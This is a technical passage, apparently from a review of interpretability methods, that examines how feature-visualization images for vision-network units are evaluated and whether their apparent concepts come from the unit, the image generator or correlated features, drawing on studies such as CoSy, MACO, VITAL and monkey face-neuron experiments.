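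The CLIP evaluation has a similar gap. For the class "tiger", it measures whether an image is closer to "good photo of a tiger" than to "bad photo of a tiger". DEXTER scored 0.96 on average. Both phrases name the class, so an attractive picture of something else might score well.

### Comparing reports instead of images

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared written descriptions. They trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, one on a balanced set of photographs and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For each age group, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier assigned to that group. The vision-language model GPT-4o mini captioned each image, and a second instance turned the captions into a report on the classifier's possible biases.

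The team then produced reports from real training images in the same way and used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the two kinds of report were. The average similarity was 0.90, and the four values ranged from 0.85 to 0.92.

This result has the same weakness as a raw similarity between two sets of faces. All the reports were written from the same instructions and cover the same kinds of people and the same topics, such as skin tone, gender and expression. Carnemolla and colleagues give no score for reports that should differ, such as those on generated younger faces and real older faces. If those also scored 0.85, a score of 0.90 would be only weak evidence of agreement.

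The similarity scores should be read with caution. The older group in the unbalanced classifier scored 0.91, even though GPT-4o mini wrote that the images showed mostly youthful characteristics, which would be a strange description of photographs of people in their fifties.

People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average for how well they identified whether gender bias was present. The researchers had told the raters beforehand whether the training data was biased, so they knew the right answer. A stricter test would give people the reports without that information and ask them which classifier was biased.

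### Misleading starting words and added cues

A prompt-based search might also settle on the word it starts with. To test this, Carnemolla and colleagues started it with misleading words, such as "lion" when the target was the class "tiger". With these starts, 76.8% of the images activated the right class, compared with 75.4% with ordinary starts. In one ordinary run for "patio", the best word changed from "head" to "house", then "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

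The search therefore does not depend much on its starting word. This removes one source of false agreement, in which a researcher starts the search with a word taken from the photographs and the search returns the same word. Agreement could still come from content that Stable Diffusion adds to every picture of a patio, because the score only measures whether the classifier predicts the right class.

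The team also checked whether their reports described features that the classifier uses. They took the most prominent visual cue from each report, added it to the name of the class, and generated new images. The share of images that activated the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. It rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for 7 and fell for 3. For "rifle", adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered it by 17 points. The cues helped overall, but some of the gain may have come from the prompts being more detailed. Testing each class with cues from other classes' reports would show how much.

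### CoSy: testing a label with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of test as its main evaluation. Unlike a test of agreement, it starts with a label that a person or program has already given the unit. It then tests whether pictures of that concept, obtained independently of the unit, activate it.

For the label "eyeglasses", CoSy would give the word to a text-to-image model, generate a set of pictures, and record the unit's activation on each. It would also record the unit's activations on a control set of natural photographs. Kopf and colleagues compare the two groups with two scores:

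- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A score of 0.5 means no difference.
- MAD is the mean activation on the generated pictures minus the mean on the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

For output units of four ImageNet networks, they compared the correct label with randomly chosen ones, a control that DEXTER's user study lacked. The average AUC was 0.98–0.99 for correct labels and 0.44–0.49 for random labels, so the test clearly distinguishes the two.

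Kopf and colleagues then tested labels for hidden units, whose correct labels are unknown. Labels from CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network. Labels from MILAN, a program that writes free-form descriptions of a unit's top images, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas", were vague and hard for an image generator to depict. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator failed to depict it.

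A unit can also have a high AUC despite many exceptions. If it scores 0.95 against 50,000 control photographs, about 2,500 of those photographs activate it more than a typical generated picture does. Some may show the concept, but if the concept is rare, most probably do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, later found that both AUC and MAD fail basic checks on how a score responds to missing or extra concept labels, and concluded that researchers should not rely on either alone.

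CoSy can reveal a mistake that can be missed when checking for agreement. Suppose a unit's photographs and optimized images both show dark sunglasses. A judge who counts any kind of glasses would report a match. But generated pictures of people in clear glasses would leave the unit inactive, so the label "eyeglasses" would get a low score. CoSy doesn't provide a better label, so the researcher would have to go back to the unit's own images to find one.

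## Whether the unit or the image generator supplies the shared concept

Even a perfect judge can only establish that a unit's real and optimized images both show glasses. The glasses in the optimized image may be there because they raise the unit's activation, or because the image generator tends to draw them.

Real and optimized images can match just because the generator has a limited range. StyleGAN2, for example, produces faces for every unit. Comparing the optimized images with images generated without targeting a unit reveals this, because faces are equally common in both.

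Matches that come from learned correlations are harder to detect. Suppose the search for the lined-skin unit uses a generator trained on CelebA that has learned to draw glasses more often on older people. Pushing the generator towards lined skin then also pushes it towards glasses. The unit's top real images also show more glasses, because older people wear them more often, so the two sets match on glasses even though removing them would not lower the activation. Untargeted output does not reveal the problem, because the extra glasses appear only when the generator is pushed towards older faces.

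### Methods that constrain the image in different ways

In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced deep generator networks, the method of searching a generator's codes that Szabó and colleagues later applied to faces. The generator supplies much of the realism in the resulting images. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, object that such a search can only produce images like the generator's training data, which makes it hard to discover that a unit prefers anything else. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, go further and say it is impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the studied model.

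Fel and colleagues developed MACO to avoid using a generator. It fixes the strengths of an image's waves, their magnitudes, at the average over natural photographs and searches only for their alignments, or phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

Here r is the list of average magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. The letter τ stands for a random crop with a little added noise, and E_τ stands for the average over such changes.

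The magnitudes carry hardly any information about objects. Combined with random phases, they produce only a cloudy texture, so if glasses appear in a MACO image, the search added them in response to the network. A match between a MACO image and the top photographs is therefore much closer to the independent case in the earlier Bayes example than a match obtained with a face generator is.

A test with other networks supports this. Fel and colleagues made MACO images for the output units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognized the intended class in 64–96% of these images, compared with 25–61% of images from the 2017 method. MACO used the same Fourier magnitudes for every class, so the recognizable content must have come from FlexiViT.

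Even MACO's constraints affect the result. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and then the noise, the score for the target class rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less like natural photographs. The fixed magnitudes also prevent an image from containing more fine detail than an average photograph, which could hide a unit's preference for dense stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

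DiffExplainer relies on a much stronger prior, a diffusion model that draws images from text. Its search adjusts a few "soft" words, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any real word:

t* = argmax_t E_z[ a(G(z, t)) ]

where G(z, t) is the image the diffusion model draws from the starting noise z and the prompt t. The program draws new noise at every step, so the prompt has to work for many images and not just one. The formula has no penalty for unnatural images because the diffusion model already draws natural-looking ones.

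This diffusion model can generate far more than faces, so its limits force fewer matches between real and optimized images. In one of Pennisi and colleagues' examples, the images generated for a classifier's "padlock" output show a wood pattern and no padlock. The diffusion model can generate padlocks, so their absence is evidence about the classifier.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the search has a second target. Pennisi and colleagues maximize a hidden unit's activation together with the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, to find out whether the unit reflects the object itself or something that merely accompanies it. They add the class target because the unit may contribute to several classes, and its image might otherwise not show the chosen one. If the chosen class is "padlock" and the image shows a padlock, the class target may have supplied it, so a match on "padlock" would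 be weak evidence that the unit responds to padlocks.

### VITAL and built-in agreement

The method in *VITAL* starts from a set of real reference images and searches for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in the network's earlier layers, instead of one that maximizes an activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

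The program compares a channel's activations in the new image and a reference image by sorting them. Suppose the activations at four positions are 3, 0, 1 and 2 in the new image, and 9, 1, 0 and 2 in the reference. Each position's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 9, 0, 1 and 2. The mean squared difference is (3 − 9)²/4 = 9, and the search changes the image to reduce it. Only one position should become strongly active, which discourages the repetitive patterns that activation maximization often produces. With 50 references, the program first averages their sorted values.

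If the references show glasses, they will activate channels that respond to glasses, and the optimization will push the image toward the same activity. The optimized image will then tend to show glasses even if the unit responds to lined skin. To counter this, *VITAL* weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. In one example, the references for a unit that detects ears also activated a background channel, and the weighting removed the background. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are.

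For output units, the standard version does not use the weights leading to the unit. To make a picture for "tiger", it takes random photographs of tigers as references and matches their activations only in the layers before the output. Replacing all the weights leading to the "tiger" output would not change the picture, so its agreement with photographs of tigers is no evidence about the output unit itself.

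A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the images VITAL made for its output units to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognized the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's images clearly show the intended class, but VITAL used photographs of that class to make them, so the shared concept may come from the photographs rather than the unit.

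A contamination test in *VITAL* shows how much the references matter:

| Images from other classes added to the references | Network assigns the intended class | CLIP recognizes the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The wrong references made the pictures much less recognizable to CLIP, while the network's outputs hardly changed. A high activation or a confident prediction therefore does not rule out that some of a picture's content came from the references. When the references were chosen at random from all classes, the pictures became incoherent.

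For hidden units, the team compared activations on the generated images with those on the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. Across 90 units, a VITAL image had a 56% chance of activating the unit more strongly than one of those photographs, compared with 26% for a MACO image, so VITAL's images activate the units strongly. MACO's low figure is surprising for a method that maximizes activation. Its settings may be partly responsible, since Zimmermann and colleagues got optimized images to activate units as strongly as the top photographs by adjusting the search for each unit.

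In the main human study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a given class name, rated how well images of hidden units matched photographs that activate those units, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the first two, it received roughly ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. On the third, the median similarity between people's descriptions and the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

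The second part directly measures agreement between real and optimized images, but VITAL had an advantage because it builds its images from photographs of the same kind. A high rating therefore mostly confirms that the method works as designed. A smaller study is more informative because it asked 42 people to predict which of two images would activate a unit more. For nine hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those of the 2017 method. Better predictions make VITAL useful for describing a unit, but they don't show that it adds independent evidence, because a method that summarizes the top photographs should help people about as much as the photographs do.

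### The images closest to natural ones

Zhou and colleagues start from a different question: if a set of images must activate a unit strongly on average, which set changes the natural distribution least? Let p(x) be the probability density of natural images, q(x) that of the images used to explain the unit, and s(x) the unit's activation. They measure the distance between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

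KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same. The task is to minimize it while keeping the average activation E_q[s] at or above a target m. If natural images already reach m, the answer is p itself. Otherwise, the solution takes four steps:

1. For a positive number β, define the tilted distribution q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
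2. Take any q that meets the target. Substituting the definition of q_β gives KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[s] + log Z.
3. The left side cannot be negative, so KL(q‖p) ≥ βE_q[s] − log Z. Since E_q[s] is at least m, KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z.
4. Choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m. Then KL(q_β‖p) = βm − log Z, the smallest value that step 3 allows. Any other q that meets the target is further from p.

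A suitable β exists if the target is within the unit's reach, because the average activation under q_β rises with β.

Suppose 6% of faces have glasses, and a unit's activation is 3 on those faces and 0 on all others. Tilting multiplies the weight of faces with glasses by exp(3β) and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 1, faces with glasses have a total weight of 0.06 × 20.1 = 1.21 and the others have 0.94, so glasses appear in 1.21/2.15 = 56% of the images. A concept that is rare in photographs can therefore dominate the explanation of a unit that responds to it.

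Suppose a second unit has an activation of 3 on faces with lined skin and 0 on other faces, whether or not they have glasses. Suppose also that 10% of faces have lined skin, and that 33% of those and 3% of the rest have glasses, so that 6% of all faces have glasses, as before.

| β | Glasses unit: images with glasses | Lined-skin unit: images with lined skin | Lined-skin unit: images with glasses |
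|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 13% |
| 1 | 56% | 69% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 91% | 30% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% | 32% |

Glasses are more than five times as common in the images targeting the lined-skin unit as in the untargeted images, although they have no effect on the unit's activation. If two images activate a unit equally, tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative frequency stays as it was in p. Features that don't affect the activation therefore keep their natural correlations with the features that do.

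Keeping optimized images close to natural ones helps show what activates a unit in practice, but makes it harder to find out which of several correlated concepts causes the activation. The top real images also come from the natural image distribution, so images from a perfect sampler for q_β would often agree with them even when both suggest the wrong concept.

### Objections to earlier methods and the tests on DINOv3

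Zhou and colleagues judge earlier methods against the tilted distribution. Selecting the top-ranked real images with a cutoff moves the set further from the distribution of natural images, p, than necessary. In a two-dimensional toy example where both methods gave an average activation of 7, the distance from p was 0.62 with a cutoff and 0.51 with tilting, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cutoff can also hide part of what a unit responds to. The generated images for one feature showed mostly green courts and painted lines at low activations and a tennis ball at high ones, so someone who saw only the top photographs might label it "tennis ball".

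One objection to optimizing an image to maximize a unit's activation is that the single result may look nothing like the images that typically activate the unit. The result also depends partly on the penalty for unnatural images. A smoothness penalty, for instance, makes the image smoother than it needs to be to activate the unit.

A test with DEXTER gives some support to their objection to text prompts. On one feature that appeared to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best activation was 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, but the result fits the idea that ordinary words describe output classes better than they describe hidden features.

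They also showed that a prompt can determine the content of an image with little change in the activation. They steered a diffusion model using both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed drastically. The most conspicuous object in an image that strongly activates a unit may therefore come from another part of the procedure, such as the prompt.

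The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, approximates the tilted distribution q_β with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without text. At each step from noise to image, it predicts the finished image, computes which change would raise the unit's activation on that prediction, and shifts the current noisy image slightly in that direction. The exact correction would require probabilities nobody can compute, so the generated images follow q_β only approximately.

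The team tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For 100 random features, they compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer at similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. Four people and two AI models, who didn't know which method was used, rated how clearly four generated images per feature showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The four people's ratings averaged 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The paper's summary table gives slightly different averages, which match the average over only three of the four people. Both AI models also preferred EnergyDPS.

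These ratings establish that the images are clearer, but not that the features respond to what the images show. A strong prior can make an image coherent by adding a setting and familiar objects. MACO adds less, which may partly explain its lower rating.

Comparing different kinds of unit gives better evidence that the unit matters. Zhou and colleagues used the same generator to make images for 100 random neurons and 100 random features. GPT-5.4 rated the neurons 2.24 on average and the features 2.90, and it rated 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features above 2.5. If the generator alone made the images coherent, the two groups should have scored about the same.

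### Weaker activations for generated images

A generator can affect a neuron's activation even when it draws the right concept. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared photographs of scenes with diffusion-made images of the same content in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* They trained an InceptionV3 network to recognize scenes from the SUN2012 dataset and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each of 793 photographs, one version of Stable Diffusion generated a new scene from a list of the objects in the photograph. Another version received both the list and the photograph, and altered the photograph slightly.

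The most relevant comparison covers neurons whose concept label matched an object in the photograph. The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither kind of image tends to produce higher activations and 1 if the photograph always does. The team repeated the experiment with another dataset, network and generator, and also compared photographs with their own degraded copies.

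| Photographs compared with | Dataset | Photograph activates the neuron more | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, from text | SUN2012 | 65.7% | 0.423 |
| Stable Diffusion, from photograph and text | SUN2012 | 74.0% | 0.664 |
| Stable Diffusion, from text | ADE20K | 71.8% | 0.568 |
| Stable Diffusion, from photograph and text | ADE20K | 53.6% | 0.186 |
| FLUX, from text | ADE20K | 69.2% | 0.523 |
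| FLUX, from photograph and text | ADE20K | 57.2% | 0.211 |
| JPEG-compressed copies | SUN2012 | 47.8% | −0.069 |
| Mildly blurred copies | SUN2012 | 50.8% | 0.034 |
| Moderately blurred copies | SUN2012 | 57.1% | 0.205 |

Images made from text alone consistently produced weaker activations, and the drop was larger than the one caused by moderate blur. The results for altered photographs are less clear. On ADE20K, the effect was about as large as that of moderate blur, and on SUN2012, the alteration visibly distorted some low-resolution photographs.

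Sen Sarma and colleagues also report larger effects, up to the maximum of 1.000, for neurons that fired strongly on the photograph. Neurons selected this way are likely to fire less on almost any altered image. JPEG copies also scored 1.000 on this measure, so a high score is little evidence about generated images in particular.

The text-only comparison has a weakness too. The team prompted for the objects but did not check that each one appeared, and a missing or small object would also lower the activation. The images also did not come from a search run for a particular unit.

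If the effect is real, a diffusion model's picture of glasses activates the unit less than a photograph of glasses does, even if people see no difference. A search for high activation would then have to compensate, perhaps by exaggerating the glasses or adding something else the unit responds to. Tests such as CoSy, which use generated pictures to check a label, might also underestimate how strongly a unit responds to the concept.

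### Tests that separate the unit from the generator

The simplest test is to run the generator without the unit. Zhang and colleagues' counts of attributes in untargeted faces provide this baseline for generators trained on CelebA. Zhou and colleagues ran the test on one DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to heart shapes. Its average activation was about 0.001 on 2,000 unguided images and 16.2 on strongly guided ones, so the generator does not produce images that strongly activate the feature by default. They did not count how often hearts appeared in either set. For a face classifier, a researcher should also steer the generator with other units from the same layer, because the lined-skin example shows that a correlation can be absent from untargeted images.

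Varying the strength of the prior gives more information. In the example above, the share of images with glasses approaches 100% for the glasses unit as β grows, but levels off at 33% for the lined-skin unit. The two units would be hard to tell apart if 95% of people with lined skin wore glasses. Szabó and colleagues weakened the penalty in their StyleGAN2 search and got caricatures, but did not count attributes. Zhou and colleagues tried three guidance strengths for the heart feature and measured how far the images moved from unguided ones. The distance rose from 29.7 to 49.5 and then 64.7, compared with 0.3 between two unguided sets. This confirms that the feature influences the images, but does not show what it adds.

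Changing the generator can expose content that comes from only one of the two generators. Such a comparison revealed the gender artifact in Szabó and colleagues' StyleGAN2 portraits. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces, one measure of image quality for the same 100 features fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. They concluded that a narrow prior can distort the result, but they measured only image quality, not whether the images still showed the same concepts. Even if two generators produce the same concept, the reason may be that both learned the same correlation. For example, two face generators trained on different celebrity photographs would probably both associate glasses with age.

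The most direct test of that possibility is a generator trained on data in which the concepts are uncorrelated. With the invented figures, a researcher could keep the overall rates of lined skin and glasses but weight the training faces so that 6% of each group have glasses:

| Faces | Share of the dataset | Share needed | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lined skin, glasses | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.18 |
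| Lined skin, no glasses | 6.7% | 9.4% | 1.40 |
| No lined skin, glasses | 2.7% | 5.4% | 2.00 |
| No lined skin, no glasses | 87.3% | 84.6% | 0.97 |

If the generator learns these proportions, tilting it towards the lined-skin unit leaves glasses in 6% of its images at every β, while tilting it towards the glasses unit still brings that share close to 100% as β increases. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, since one of their generators was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on ordinary faces.

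Reweighting works only for labeled concepts. CelebA has no label for lined skin, so a researcher would have to balance glasses against Young, the label on which Wu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. Glasses could also remain correlated with grey hair or with something unlabeled.

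## Whether the shared concept is what the unit responds to

People can misname the concept that real and optimized images share, even when the image generator did not cause the match. Suppose the photographs that most activate a unit show bald heads, and so does an image optimized from noise with a weak prior. The unit may respond to baldness, to age or maleness (bald people tend to be older men), or to any bright, smooth region above the eyes. Optimizing an image for that last feature would produce something people recognize as a bald head, even if no prior favoured one. The photographs and the optimized image would then both contain the feature the unit responds to, but people would mislabel it as baldness.

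To choose between such features, a researcher needs images in which they occur separately.

### Separating baldness from age

Consider two invented units, one that responds mostly to baldness and one that responds mostly to age. The table gives their average activations on 1,000 faces:

| Faces | Number | Baldness unit | Age unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, bald | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Older, not bald | 200 | 2 | 8 |
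| Younger, bald | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Younger, not bald | 780 | 1 | 1 |

Older bald people activate both units most, so the top nine photographs could be the same for both. Comparing bald and non-bald faces does not distinguish the units either. The age unit averages 8.3 on bald faces and 2.4 on the rest, mostly because 90% of the bald people are older, compared with 20% of the others.

Comparing people of similar age removes the problem. Among older people, baldness adds 7 to the baldness unit's activation but only 1 to the age unit's, and the same is true among younger people.

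This comparison relies on very few faces. Two in a thousand would be about 400 of CelebA's images, and some of those might show people with short or tightly pulled-back hair, since the audit by Wu and colleagues found that the label "bald" was often wrong. Comparing people of similar age also leaves other explanations open, because young bald people are mostly men and have a bright, smooth region above the eyes.

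### Changing one attribute of one face

A researcher who can't find enough suitable photographs can make them. In a paired edit, the researcher takes a photograph x, changes one attribute to get x′, and measures how much the activation changes. The average over n faces is

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ′) − a(xᵢ)]

The person, pose and lighting are the same in both copies, so they can't explain a difference between them. A few well-chosen edits can separate several hypotheses. For photographs of young people with hair, the predictions would be:

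| Edit | If the unit responds to baldness | If it responds to age | If it responds to a bright, smooth region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hair | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Add wrinkles and grey hair | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Remove the hair and put the scalp in shadow | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Add a pale swimming cap | Little change | Little change | Rises |

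Running the same edits on women as well as men would show whether the response depends on maleness.

An editing tool may change more than the intended concept. One built on a face generator may add wrinkles when it removes hair, because generators learn such correlations from their training photographs. The researcher should therefore have someone estimate the person's age in both copies without knowing which is which. The researcher should also make an irrelevant edit of similar size, such as recolouring a shirt, to measure how much any retouching changes the activation. If a unit is already close to its highest activation, adding the right concept may have no visible effect, so the researcher should also remove the concept from faces that have it.

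### Concept directions that depend on the background

*Probing the Probes* describes an experiment that works like a large set of paired edits. The researchers trained directions in a layer of a ResNet-50, each of which combines the layer's activations into one score for a concept. The concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, and the training for each used 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. The standard directions classified 82.9% of new photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

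The researchers then replaced the background of every test photograph with a random image that did not contain the object, and accuracy fell to 55.1%. A direction labeled "horse" may therefore depend heavily on the pasture in the background.

Part of the drop could come from the edited photographs looking unnatural, but probably not most of it. Accuracy fell much less on the same edits, from 63.3% to 59.0%, with a training method that used outlines of the objects, although this method also started from a lower accuracy.

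In a second experiment, the researchers trained directions on photographs that didn't contain the object. For "horse", they collected photographs without horses that the standard direction had misclassified as horses, and trained a new direction to recognize those. Across all the concepts, the new directions still classified 74% of photographs correctly, compared with 81% for the standard ones in the same experiment. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, while the standard directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between the new and standard directions is expected, because the new ones were trained on the standard ones' errors. The 74% accuracy is more informative, because it shows that things that accompany an object are often enough to identify photographs of it.

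The optimized images revealed much of this dependence. The image for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road, the one for "boat" contained water, and the one for "horse" contained grass or hay. The top photographs for "car" also showed roads and buildings, but the researchers found photographs less effective for noticing false cues. This makes sense, since viewers expect to see a road under a car in a photograph, while a road appears in an image optimized from noise because it raised the score.

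For "building" and some other concepts, the directions often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. This cue was hard to spot in either the real or the optimized images, and the researchers found it only by mapping how much each part of a photograph contributed to the score.

A researcher who expected a car would have found one in both the photographs and the optimized image and reported agreement. The label "car" would have been partly right. To notice the road, the researcher would have had to list everything the images shared instead of just checking for a car.

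### Letting the optimization choose the edit

Paired edits can test only the explanations a researcher has thought of. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph and lets the optimization find a change that raises the activation. In simplified form, it searches for

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ]

where x₀ is the original photograph and h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer of the network. The second term penalizes images that the early layer processes differently from the original. With a very large λ, nothing visible changes. With λ at zero, new shapes can appear all over the picture. The developers also tried penalizing changes to the pixels directly, but this produced faint patterns across the background, while the early-layer penalty kept the changes near the relevant parts of the picture.

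For the "baldness" unit, a researcher could start the optimization from a photo of a young person with a full head of hair. If the result has lined skin and the same hair, the unit probably responds to age. If the hair recedes, the unit responds to either baldness or a bright, smooth region, and a further edit can distinguish the two. The method uses no face generator, so it has no learned tendency to age people as it removes their hair.

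The changes made to a photograph do not always show what the unit was responding to in the original. When the developers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed a lot, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. They therefore recommend a mask that shows changes only in regions that already contributed to the activation. The mask is useful for explaining a single photograph, but leaving it off may reveal more about what the unit responds to in general.

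The method also addresses the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that a network processes optimized images differently from photographs. On the same kind of measure, accentuated photographs of a class resembled other photographs of that class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. The developers excluded comparisons between an accentuated image and its own original, which would have inflated the result. Still, images that start as photographs and must stay close to them should score higher on this measure than images that start from noise.

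In a test with people, accentuation slightly improved predictions of what would activate a unit. For each of 50 units in InceptionV1, the developers chose a photograph patch that activated the unit strongly but that the network represented differently from the unit's top patch, the one that activated it most. Participants saw two other patches that resembled the chosen one and picked the one they thought would activate the unit. About 98 people took part in each condition. They were right 58.4% of the time with the accentuated patch, 55.9% with the unit's top patch and 50.3% with no help. The advantage of accentuation was statistically significant (p = 0.021). After the correction for guessing used earlier, these scores are equivalent to knowing the answer 17% of the time with the accentuated patch and 12% with the top patch.

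*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that revealing a false cue may require the optimization to move far from the original photograph, which the method's penalty discourages.

### Face neurons that respond to images without faces

Neuroscientists have faced the same naming problem for decades. They call some neurons in the monkey visual cortex face neurons because these neurons fire more for faces than for other objects. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues tested whether these neurons respond to faces as a category or to visual features that faces usually have.

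They measured each neuron's preference with

selectivity = (r_face − r_object) / (r_face + r_object)

where r is the average firing rate above background. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if its selectivity was above 0.5, which for positive rates means that it fired more than three times as much for faces as for objects.

Researchers can't compute the gradient of a living neuron, so the team used a method called XDream, which works by trial and error:

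1. An image generator draws a set of pictures, which at first look like noise.
2. The monkey views the pictures while electrodes record how strongly the neuron fires.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the pictures that produced the most firing and varies them to make the next set.
4. The process repeats, and the pictures gradually evolve towards ones that excite the neuron more.

The generator can draw approximate objects but is not limited to realistic ones. Overall, the evolved images excited face neurons about as much as photographs of faces did. But one neuron fired 26 more times per second than its background rate for human faces and 64 more for its evolved images.

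The team then showed people 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces. In two of the six experiments, people said whether each image contained a face, or rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5:

| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Photographs of faces, redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
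| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

People still saw faces in most of the redrawn photographs, which served as a control, so the generator was able to draw a recognizable face. The images it made for the face neurons did not contain recognizable faces, even though they made those neurons fire strongly.

The other experiments gave similar results. People asked to describe the images evolved for face neurons in one word said "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" about 4%. When they chose from five categories, they picked "face" 44% of the time when it was an option, compared with 97% for photographs of faces and 27% for images evolved for other neurons. When they chose which of two photographs an evolved image resembled more, they picked dogs about as often as faces. When they were told to click on the mouth,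 their clicks were much more scattered on evolved images than on real faces.

Bardon and colleagues also found that, among ordinary photographs, face neurons fired more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This pattern was stronger in neurons with a stronger preference for faces, even among photographs of objects. The evolved images, however, produced strong firing despite low ratings. The team concluded that face neurons respond to visual features that accompany faces and not to the category itself.

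Other work on monkeys fits this conclusion. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that neurons in two face-selective areas responded mainly to single features of a face and very little to particular combinations. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* finds that when people see a face in an object, the object's parts account for most of the neurons' response to it. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, by Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, reports that such neurons are also sensitive to things that usually appear together.

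One reservation is that the neurons belonged to monkeys and the raters were people, so a monkey might see a face where a person does not. Another is that a neuron can help to detect faces without responding only to faces. Bardon and colleagues accept that these neurons may do so, and say that testing it would require changing the neurons' activity.

The same reasoning applies to artificial units. All of a unit's top photographs can show faces even though the unit responds just as strongly to an image in which people see no face. If the team had used a generator that drew only faces, the evolved images would have shown faces too, and the match would have confirmed the wrong description. The control with redrawn photographs is also easy to copy. A researcher who finds no bald heads in a unit's optimized images could redraw its top photographs with the same generator and check whether people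 still see baldness in them.

The percentages do not carry over to artificial units, because they depend on these neurons, this generator and these images. The difference between species no longer applies either, although people and networks may still respond to different things in the same picture. Artificial units are also much easier to study. Recording time limited how many images the team could show a monkey, but a researcher can measure an artificial unit on every photograph in a dataset and on any number of edited versions. Researchers have less reason to stop at "features that accompany faces", because they can find out which features those are.

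### Adversarial images that activate the same units

The images evolved for face neurons looked strange, but adversarial images can look like ordinary photographs. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, used such images to test whether units that seem to detect objects respond to the objects people see.

They made ten altered copies of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Each copy had a small amount of added noise, chosen to make three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) assign it to a wrong target class. For each unit, they then collected the 1% of real photographs and the 1% of altered images that activated it most.

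To compare the two sets, they counted classes. Let p be the share of a unit's top real photographs in each class. Let q be the same shares for its top altered images, counted by what the original photograph showed, and let q̃ be the shares counted by the target class. The two measures of similarity are

CS₁ = pᵀCq / √(pᵀCp · qᵀCq)

CS₂ = pᵀCq̃ / √(pᵀCp · q̃ᵀCq̃)

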